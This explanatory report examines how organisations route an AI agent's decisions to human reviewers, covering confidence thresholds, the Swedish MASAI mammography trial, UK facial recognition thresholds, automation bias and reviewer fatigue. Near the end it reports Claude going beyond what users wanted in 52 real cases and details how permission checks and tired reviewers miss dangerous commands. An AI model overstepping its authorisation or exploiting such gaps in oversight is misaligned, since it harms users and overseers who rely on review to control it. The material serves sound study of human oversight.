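When several actions share the same reviewers, the retailer should rank cases by expected loss instead of by score. A refund that scores 0.80 has an expected loss of $16. A bulk cancellation that scores 0.98 has an expected loss of $160, but a queue sorted from lowest score to highest would put the refund first.

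A fixed number of reviews is easier to staff than a fixed threshold, but it is less safe when an error creates more doubtful cases. Suppose a faulty price list triples the number of doubtful refunds. With a fixed threshold, the queue grows and a manager notices. If employees review only 100 refunds, they are as busy as before, and the agent pays the rest automatically. The retailer could keep the threshold and let the extra refunds wait, since a day's delay does little harm.

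### Learning when a person would do better

A review threshold depends only on how likely the agent is to be wrong. But people also find some cases harder than others, and these aren't always the ones the agent is likely to get wrong. "Learning to defer" methods also estimate how well a person would do on each case.

Let h be the chance that an employee who takes over the decision gets it right. The retailer should hand over the case when

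(h − p) × L > c

Paying $4 to review an $80 refund is worthwhile only if the employee's chance of being right is more than five percentage points higher than the agent's. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time on two kinds of claim. Employees are right about damaged goods 97% of the time because they are good at judging photographs, but about duplicate charges only 88% of the time because they misread long bank statements. The retailer should send the damage claims to employees and leave the duplicate charges to the agent. An ordinary confidence threshold of 0.95 would send both kinds to employees, who would make slightly more mistakes on duplicate charges than the agent.

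CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, applies this idea to medical images. It learns from past cases when to rely on an AI model's reading and when to defer to clinicians. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) compares it with a British breast screening programme in which two people read each mammogram and arbitration settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

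The comparison used stored, de-identified mammograms, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as "hypothetical". The result shows that the AI model and the clinicians had different strengths that a simple rule could exploit, but not how clinicians would perform if they knew a computer had already dealt with the easy cases.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found a similar division of strengths for liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the AI model was better at diagnosing early scarring. A system that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

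The main obstacle for the retailer is data. To estimate h, it needs cases that an employee decided without seeing the agent's answer, and where it later learned the right answer. It would have to create these, for example by having employees decide a few hundred old claims from scratch. The estimates would also go out of date when experienced employees left.

#### Conformal prediction

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a way to choose among several human experts without training a model to do it. The method uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one.

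Suppose the retailer's classifier labels messages as refund requests, cancellations or delivery questions, and the retailer wants the set to include the right label at least 90% of the time. The retailer takes a sample of past messages with known labels and looks up the probability the classifier gave the correct label for each one. It then chooses a cut-off so that about 90% of those probabilities are at or above it. If the cut-off is 0.20, the set for each new message contains every label with a probability of at least 0.20. A message with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 has two labels in its set, so an employee decides between them. If the set has only one label, the agent goes ahead.

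The guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, although a poor classifier will produce larger sets and more work. But the guarantee assumes that the new messages are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning roughly that shuffling them together would make no difference. A new product or a new kind of fraud can break this assumption.

The guarantee is also an average over all messages, so the error rate can be higher among the messages that the agent handles alone, which is the rate the retailer most needs to know. Suppose the agent handles 600 out of 1,000 messages alone because they get a single label, and 90 of those labels are wrong. If the sets for the other 400 messages leave out the right label only 10 times, the overall figure is still 90%, but only 85% of the messages that the agent handles alone have the right label.

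### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that a score can direct human attention well comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but the second reading finds only about one extra cancer per 2,300 women (0.44 per 1,000), according to a meta-analysis that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether an AI system could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

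Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the examinations. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

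The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
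| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds.

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. They were the trial's main outcome because finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, since some would never have harmed the patient. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, and it did. The estimate was 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more.

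Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as fewer missed cancers, based on 82 interval cancers with AI support compared with 93 with double reading. That difference could easily be due to chance, and an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* noted that it wasn't statistically significant. The trial is strong evidence that the AI-supported method was about as safe as double reading and took much less work, but weaker evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

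The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the routing rule. Single reading explains the lower workload, but the radiologists also saw the scores and the marked areas, and either could have helped them find more cancers. The researchers showed the scores hoping that radiologists would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

#### What made the trial possible

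A radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, however low its score, so the trial doesn't show that it is safe to let an AI system act alone when its score is favourable. In the retailer's equivalent, one employee would check every refund and a second employee would check only the riskiest ones.

The researchers also had good reason to trust the score before they started. Earlier studies had tested the same version of the software on past mammograms, and 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening scored 10, as did 45% of interval cancers. Few companies have tested an agent's confidence scores this thoroughly, and a company whose supplier updates the model every few months would have to repeat the tests after each update.

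The task was narrow and stable. All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and the question for the radiologists was always whether to call the woman back. Most of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read mammograms alone. The radiologists often disagreed with the software. Among the roughly 1% of examinations that it rated as extra high risk, they called back only 38.9% of the women, although their instructions were to call back all except obvious false positives.

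The trial had safeguards in case the method failed. After the first 80,000 women, the researchers checked that AI-supported screening was finding more than three cancers per 1,000 women, the minimum they had set for safety, and it was finding 6.1. When the software failed to score an examination, it went to standard double reading. The retailer can easily copy this rule by sending any refund without a score to an employee.

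The researchers could also find out what the radiologists had missed, because they checked pathology reports and a cancer registry and waited two years. The retailer will hear from customers who got too little money, but rarely from those who got too much.

Hernström and colleagues warn that the results may not apply elsewhere, since the trial used one AI system in one country, where radiologists call back relatively few women. The more modest general lesson for routing is that if a score ranks cases well, an organisation can move human effort from the many safe cases to the few risky ones without getting worse results.

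### Keeping risk and confidence apart

The MASAI score measured the risk of cancer, not how uncertain the software was. A score of 10 meant that cancer was relatively likely, and the software might have been almost certain about it. A rule that sent only uncertain cases to a second radiologist could have missed out an obvious tumour while sending on a harmless but ambiguous shadow.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records risk and confidence separately. AI agents with roles such as nurse, doctor and specialist review a medical case at up to three levels. Each agent rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, states its confidence in that rating from 0 to 1, and recommends whether to pass the case up. A case can move up if a single agent recommends it, although the level above may refuse it. The second level accepted 85.0% of the cases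 it was offered, and the third accepted 70.1%.

The system can also refer cases to a human doctor. Kim and colleagues found that the agents' confidence was typically higher in the cases they referred than in the others. Most cases with confidence above about 0.90 had been rated high or critical risk. The score measured confidence in the risk rating, so 95% confidence that a patient is in danger is a very good reason to call a doctor. A rule that referred only low-confidence cases would have missed many of the most dangerous ones.

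There is only limited evidence that the system requests human feedback at the right times. Six doctors assessed 20 cases. The system got 40% right without the doctors' feedback and 60% with it, while the doctors averaged 51.8% by themselves. The doctors agreed moderately well on how necessary human oversight was, but hardly at all on whether the system's final recommendations were appropriate.

The design also depends on an AI agent to rate the risk. If the agent mistakes a dangerous case for a routine one, it may never pass the case on for further review. Kim and colleagues found that removing the agents at the lowest level, which check cases first, reduced safety the most. They also found that putting the most capable models at that level worked nearly as well as using them everywhere.

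The retailer's gates avoid this problem when they rely on facts that software can check, such as the size of a payment, and use the agent's confidence only to add reviews. The employee should also see why a case has arrived. For a large payment to a new account, the employee needs to confirm who will receive the money. For a low confidence score, the employee should reread the customer's message, which the agent may have misunderstood. The employee couldn't tell which check to do first from a single priority number that combined risk and confidence.

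## When does confidence send the wrong cases to review?

If a routing rule relies on confidence, employees review the cases the agent is unsure about, and the rest take effect without review. The rule works only if the confident cases are mostly right. When they aren't, the review queue can still look normal because the confident errors never enter it.

### Confident errors

A review threshold can catch only errors with low confidence scores. Refunds that the model overconfidently scores at 0.97 go through unchecked, even though they lose the retailer an average of $8 each and a review costs only $4.

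A model can make all its errors with high confidence. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol never gave a confidence score below 90, so a reviewer who checked only answers below 90 would have seen none of its errors.

Agents are more likely to be confidently wrong when a message is clear but they have the wrong facts than when the message is ambiguous, which often makes them unsure. Suppose a supplier extends the warranty on its kettles from one year to two, and nobody updates the agent's instructions. The agent then refuses 40 valid claims a month, each with a confidence score of 0.98. Raising the review threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 wouldn't catch any of these refusals. Raising it to 0.99 would, but in the earlier refund example it would also send 60% of refunds to employees. Using software to check every refusal against the supplier's current warranty list, whatever the agent's confidence, would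 cost the company less.

### Changed data

An organisation checks confidence scores on past cases, but new cases may differ, a problem researchers call dataset shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared many methods of estimating uncertainty to see how shift affects accuracy and calibration. They note that shift is common in real use, because the training sample was unrepresentative or because conditions change over time.

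Language models can have the same problem when the type of question changes. In *BAS*, the leading models were well calibrated on multiple-choice medical questions but not in harder settings. A company that checked a model's confidence scores only on easy questions could trust them too much on hard ones.

The scores can also become misleading when the mix of cases changes, even if the agent handles each kind of case as well as before. Suppose that in spring the retailer checks refunds with a score of 0.97. Ordinary claims make up 95% of them, and the agent gets 98% of those right. The other 5% are claims for gifts, made by someone other than the buyer, and the agent gets only 70% of those right. Overall, about 97% of the refunds are correct, so the score looks well calibrated.

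In December, gifts rise to 40% of these refunds, and only about 87% of all the refunds are correct. The average loss on an $80 refund rises from $2.72 to $10.56, but the scores don't change, so the agent still pays the refunds automatically. The retailer could easily have missed the problem in spring, because a check of 200 refunds would have included only about ten gifts, three of them wrong. It should check more gift claims before December, or send them all to employees until it has.

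### Different error rates between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) studied models that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. It found that this usually improves average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups of people, which an organisation won't notice if it measures only the average.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 refunds, 100 of them for customers who write to the retailer in a second language.

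| | First language | Second language | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct with no threshold | 95% | 80% | 93.5% |
| Refunds above the threshold | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Correct above the threshold | 99% | 75% | 97% |

The threshold raises the overall accuracy of automatic refunds from 93.5% to 97%, but the gap between customers writing in their first language and those writing in a second language grows from 15 percentage points to 24. The agent's confidence is usually low when it misinterprets a first-language writer, so an employee sees the case, but it is often high when the agent misinterprets an unusual phrase from a second-language writer. The threshold therefore removes most errors for the first group and few for the second.

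Customers in the second group also wait for an employee more often, since 40% of their refunds go to review, compared with 20% for the first group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* didn't measure the harm from such delays and left that to later research.

The method can still work well if the model is equally accurate for every group before anyone applies a threshold, so the retailer should first compare accuracy between groups on all its cases. If the agent is less accurate for some customers, translating their messages before it reads them may help more than adjusting the threshold.

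### Facial recognition thresholds

Disputes over facial recognition show how much can depend on a threshold. The software scores how alike two faces look and reports a possible match if the score is above the threshold. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

#### Amazon and the members of Congress

In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, tested Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition. It compared photos of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, using Amazon's default confidence threshold of 80%. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress, so the software wrongly matched about 10% of the members of colour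 and 4% of the others.

Amazon objected to the 80% confidence setting, which it considered acceptable for photos of things like hot dogs and chairs, according to The Washington Times (2018). Amazon said it recommended at least 95% for police work. A company spokesperson also said people should use the service to help them consider options, not to make "fully autonomous decisions", according to Axios' *Why it matters* (2018). But Axios noted that nothing stopped police from using it differently.

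The ACLU's test shows that using a general-purpose tool's default settings for a serious decision can be dangerous, though it doesn't show how many false matches would have remained at a 95% threshold. Amazon's advice protects people only if the police know about it and follow it.

The 80% measures how similar two photos are, but it is easy to misread as the chance that they show the same person. That chance depends partly on how many photos the software searches. Comparing 535 politicians with 25,000 photos takes about 13.4 million comparisons. The 28 false matches amount to about one in every 480,000 comparisons, but they affected about one politician in 19. Police who search a larger database at the same threshold should expect more false matches, even if the software is equally accurate on each pair.

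#### The UK police database

British police can compare an image of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million photos taken in custody. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes that test. The laboratory took photos of 401 volunteers and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images. In some searches the volunteer was in the database, so the software should have found them. In others the volunteer wasn't, so any match was false.

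| Threshold | True matches found | Searches with a false match: everyone | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A higher threshold reduced false matches for both black and white women but increased the ratio between their false match rates. Searches for black women were about five times as likely as those for white women to return a false match at 0.70, 12 times at 0.75 and almost 100 times at 0.80. Over the same range, the gap between the two rates fell from 57 percentage points to 10. That gap is a better guide to how many extra people the bias could harm. The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise, because the rate for white women probably comes from a single false match in about 800 searches.

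At the strictest threshold, 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found 98% of the true matches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for black volunteers. This difference matters when police are trying to identify a missing person or someone who has died.

The effect on the public also depends on who the police are looking for, because a false match usually shows someone from the same group as the person in the image. Black women made up 37% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70 when each group had the same number of searches. When the laboratory adjusted the searches to reflect arrest numbers, their share fell to 9%. To estimate who will be affected, an organisation therefore needs both the error rate for each group and the number of real cases from each.

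#### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) then raised the threshold enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The NPCC lowered the threshold in November 2024. The public learned of this only in December 2025.

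At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have reduced the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. These figures don't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, the system found 92% of the true matches even at a threshold of 0.90. If police images were as clear as the test photos, most of the lost leads would probably have been false. But the volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well posed, and the National Physical Laboratory notes that the range of scores can change with image quality, so blurry police images may have lowered the scores of many true matches too.

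The police could have found out by checking a random sample of the searches that lost their matches to see how many had pointed to the right person. They may not have had the records to do so. In 2026 the police inspectorate found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they were using the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

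The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using, but the Home Office said that over 99% of searches at the operational setting found the true match. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches were much more common for black women.

The government's main defence was that people check every match. As of November 2025, forces hadn't reported any wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after a facial recognition search wrongly matched him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that Thames Valley Police officers had compared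 the images themselves before the arrest. The force later acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed. The inspectorate couldn't be certain whether the bias it examined had led to any wrongful arrests.

In November 2026, the government announced plans for a new law and an independent regulator with the power to pause deployments. Police forces will have to show evidence from independent tests that their software isn't biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The government also plans to give police a new algorithm in 2027. The Home Office says police can use it at settings where its performance doesn't differ significantly between groups. If that holds for real police images, police will no longer have to accept more bias to get more leads.

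### Long tasks

Confidence in a whole task can be much lower than confidence in each of its steps. Suppose the agent handles a damaged-goods claim in 20 steps, such as finding the order, reading the photos and calculating the refund. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. With a review threshold of 95% for each step, no step would go to an employee, yet nearly one claim in five would contain an error.

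For all 20 steps to be right 95% of the time, each step must be right about 99.7% of the time. Small calibration errors also compound across steps. If steps that score 0.99 are really right 97% of the time, only 54% of the claims will be free of errors.

Real steps usually aren't independent. If each step goes wrong in 1% of claims, the share of claims without errors could range from 80%, if no claim has more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors occur in the same claims. An agent may also notice an early mistake and correct it. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case, but it is a sensible starting point until the retailer has measured how often whole claims go wrong.

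The retailer could ask the agent for a single confidence score for the finished claim, but Kaddour and colleagues found that agents are often poor judges of their own work. A better check would be for software to compare the order number, amount and recipient with the retailer's records just before payment. This would catch many errors from earlier steps, however confident the agent was.

### The wrong question

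An agent can be rightly confident about the wrong question even when the customer isn't an impostor. The retailer's agent might be 99% sure, correctly, that a customer's heater arrived broken, but that doesn't give it permission to pay a $1,500 refund. It might also be certain that another customer returned a coat one day after the deadline, but refusing the refund would be unfair if the retailer's courier had delivered the coat a week late. Someone can also make the agent confident by manipulating its input.

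These problems need different checks. Software can enforce a limit on what the agent may pay, but an employee has to decide what is fair, or a clear policy has to define it. A more accurate model wouldn't solve either problem, because the agent has the facts right in both examples.

Police use of facial recognition has a similar problem. A high score means that two faces look alike, which doesn't prove that they belong to the same person, let alone that the person committed a crime. Officers are supposed to look for other evidence before acting on a match, but HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from the police inspectorate, says that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand this. A match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of the 779 database users in a Home Office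 survey were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update.

An AI system should label its confidence score with the claim it applies to. "99% sure that the item is damaged" is harder to mistake for permission to pay than "confidence: 99%".

### Sampling the automated cases

Reviewing low-scoring cases doesn't show how often the agent is wrong on the others, so the retailer also needs to check a random sample of the cases the agent handles alone.

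Suppose the agent handles 8,000 of its 10,000 monthly cases without review. Employees check a random 300 of these 8,000, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each, and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%, so there could still be up to about 80 errors in the 8,000 cases.

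The result also depends on how many errors the employees checking the cases catch. If they notice only 70% of errors, the upper limit rises to about 1.4%, or 114 errors. If they catch every error and find three in the 300 cases, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%, or about 200 errors a month.

Smaller error rates take much more work to confirm. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, employees would have to check about 3,000 cases without finding an error, which would take 150 hours. This is another reason to keep employee approval for bank account changes, even if the agent's record looks good.

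#### How large a sample?

A sample's precision depends mainly on the number of cases in it, and much less on their percentage of the total. British police forces must audit 1% of their facial recognition records. Some forces ran more than 25,000 searches in a year and others fewer than 1,000, according to Biometric Update, so the rule requires about 250 checks from one force and fewer than ten from another.

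Suppose each audit checked whether the software's match was correct, and no force found an error. The error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2% for a force that made 250 checks, and as high as 26% for one that made ten. A minimum number of checks for every force would therefore be more useful than a fixed percentage. The retailer should also set a minimum for each of its smaller customer groups and less common types of claim, because a single random sample may include hardly any of them.

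Many police forces didn't even meet the existing rule. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces had audited the correct number of records and ten had audited more. Another 22 had sent incomplete information or none, seven hadn't appointed an auditor, and two had auditors who couldn't access the database. The retailer can avoid some of these problems by having software select the cases each week and send them to a named employee.

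### When to recalibrate

Recalibrating means comparing the scores with real outcomes again and, if necessary, changing the threshold. The retailer should do this whenever it changes something that could affect the agent's answers, such as its instructions, tools or policies. It should also recalibrate before a new product or group of customers brings in unfamiliar cases.

A new model always needs recalibration, even if it is more accurate than the old one, because one model may overestimate its results and its successor underestimate them, as in *AgentTime*. The National Physical Laboratory likewise warns that thresholds for different facial recognition algorithms aren't directly comparable. British police will therefore have to choose a new threshold when they get their new algorithm.

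Before a new model goes live, the retailer can test it on past refunds with known outcomes and use the results to reset the threshold. It should then check more live cases than usual for a few weeks, since past refunds may not resemble new ones. The retailer also needs to know when its supplier updates the model, so it should use a fixed version where possible.

Regular checks are also necessary because some changes are unplanned. The UK's data protection regulator recommended regular accuracy checks after auditing police use of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The retailer can use its monthly sample for these checks if it allows for chance. If it expects 1.5% of automatic refunds to be wrong, a sample of 300 should contain four or five errors. Six or more would occur by chance in about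 30% of months, so six errors in one month are no cause for alarm. Ten or more would occur by chance in less than 2% of months, so the retailer should then lower the number of automatic refunds and recalibrate.

A sudden change in the number of cases sent to review is another warning sign, even if the number falls. Suppose the share of refunds below the threshold drops from 20% to 8% after a model update. The new model may be better or only more confident. The retailer shouldn't count the shorter queue as an improvement until employees have checked a sample of the refunds that the old model would have sent to review.

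## Does human review catch the errors it is sent?

Sending a case to an employee reduces risk only if the employee notices the errors in it. Suppose the retailer's routing rule sends 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly cases to review, and 100 of those 2,000 (5%) are wrong. If employees catch 70% of the errors, 30 still take effect with an employee's approval. If they catch only 20%, 80 take effect, with the same matrix, threshold and queue.

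Reviewers' catch rate is the share of wrong outputs they stop. A retailer that hasn't measured it doesn't know how much protection review provides, and experiments suggest the rate can be far below 70%.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) distinguishes two common results. In an omission error, a person doesn't recognise that the system has gone wrong. In a commission error, the person follows the system without considering evidence against it. An employee who doesn't notice that a refund is for the wrong order makes an omission error. An employee makes a commission error by approving a refund for a broken heater when the customer's photo shows a working one.

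People can also be too suspicious. They tend to forgive other people's errors more easily than an algorithm's, so an employee who remembers one absurd refund the AI proposed may start to reject good ones.

Green and Chen tested how people use a risk score to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial, a routine decision in American courts. They recruited 554 people online and gave each one descriptions of 25 real defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released, would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. One group also saw a computer's estimate. The courts had released all of these defendants, so Green and Chen knew what happened next, and they paid a bonus for accurate estimates.

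Participants who saw the computer's estimates were less accurate than the estimates themselves, so they would have done better to copy them. Those who were more confident in their performance tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the computer's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. An organisation therefore can't find out whether its reviewers are effective by asking them.

Review also introduced a bias that the score's designers had tried to keep out. The score didn't use race, but participants could see each defendant's race, as judges can. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it influenced participants 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was black. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a higher risk than the score if the defendant was black.

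These participants were members of the public, and judges may behave differently. From 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score. The recommendation based on the score was immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Judges often departed from the recommendation, so they were not following the score too readily.

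A score can also change what reviewers pay attention to. In experiments on pretrial release and lending, participants who saw risk scores became more risk-averse, according to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk summary. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) points out that better predictions may not lead to better decisions when a decision has to balance several goals. If the retailer puts a fraud score at the top of every refund request, employees may stop more fraud but also refuse more honest customers.

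### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in most review queues.

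The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two results in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
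| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text or other content | +0.19 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but people often made the AI's results worse. The last figure is uncertain because it comes from only 34 results, and the true effect could be zero. Even so, creative tasks did clearly better than decisions.

In two tasks from one set of experiments, people working with an AI system were more accurate than the AI alone only on the task that people were already better at. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and together they reached 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

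This supports learning to defer, but the employee and agent have to be compared on the cases that reach the queue. For example, an agent might decide 97% of all refunds correctly but only 80% of those below the review threshold, while an employee working alone decides 90% of either group correctly. The employee would make more errors than the agent across all refunds but could still improve the decisions in the queue.

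The experiments behind the average also had very different results, and the AI systems they tested are now several years old. Most measured ordinary accuracy or quality, so they provide little evidence about whether a reviewer would stop a rare but disastrous payment. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on.

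### Judging an answer by its explanation

Employees who review a language model's work usually see a fluent explanation with each answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether such explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all much older than current models.

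When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence scores reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The scores therefore contained useful information about likely errors that readers didn't get from the text.

Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. This is a particular danger when the retailer's employees review draft settlements, because they may take three careful paragraphs about a complaint as evidence that the agent has read the order correctly.

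Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording, so that some explanations began with "I am not sure" and others with "I am sure". When they selected the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates noticeably improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

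This may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an AI system's confidence made no significant difference to results. An employee can see from a low score that something may be wrong, but not what the right refund is. Most participants in the experiment had no expertise in the subjects, while the retailer's employees can open the order, the photos and the payment record. The screen should show employees those records and keep the agent's explanation short.

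People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own, an effect called anchoring. For large refunds, the employee could read the claim and enter an amount before seeing what the agent proposed. This takes longer, so it makes little sense for a $15 refund.

### Approving too many requests

When an agent asks permission for every step, reviewers can start approving requests out of habit. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

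A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people aren't paying attention. If 97% of the requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, which suggests they think harder about a plan than about a single command. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

A better test is to plant an error and see which reviewers notice it. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it.

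Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the retailer's employees caught errors at the testers' average rate, they would miss about 86 of the 100 errors in the monthly queue.

The decline fits the idea that people tire of approving things but doesn't prove it, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the beginning. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, so they had less reason to read carefully than an employee who may have to explain a missing $8,000.

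Anthropic used the test to support its decision to let an automatic check replace most permission requests. That check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

The planted commands were obvious, however, and subtler problems are harder for the software to catch. When Anthropic earlier tested its automatic check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the check missed 17% of them. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. The user is the best person to ask whether they agreed, and Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

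Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn off the check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A company that requires approval for harmless steps may therefore end up with no human review of dangerous ones.

### A model of reviewer fatigue

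If tired reviewers miss more, a company could in theory make a system less safe by sending them more cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this for coding agents. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds the reviewer's capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the catch rate would be 60% at the 45th review and 20% at the 65th.

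Turan applied the model to 125 actions, of which 83 needed human approval or should not have run. The set was deliberately difficult, with many ambiguous or disguised commands.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

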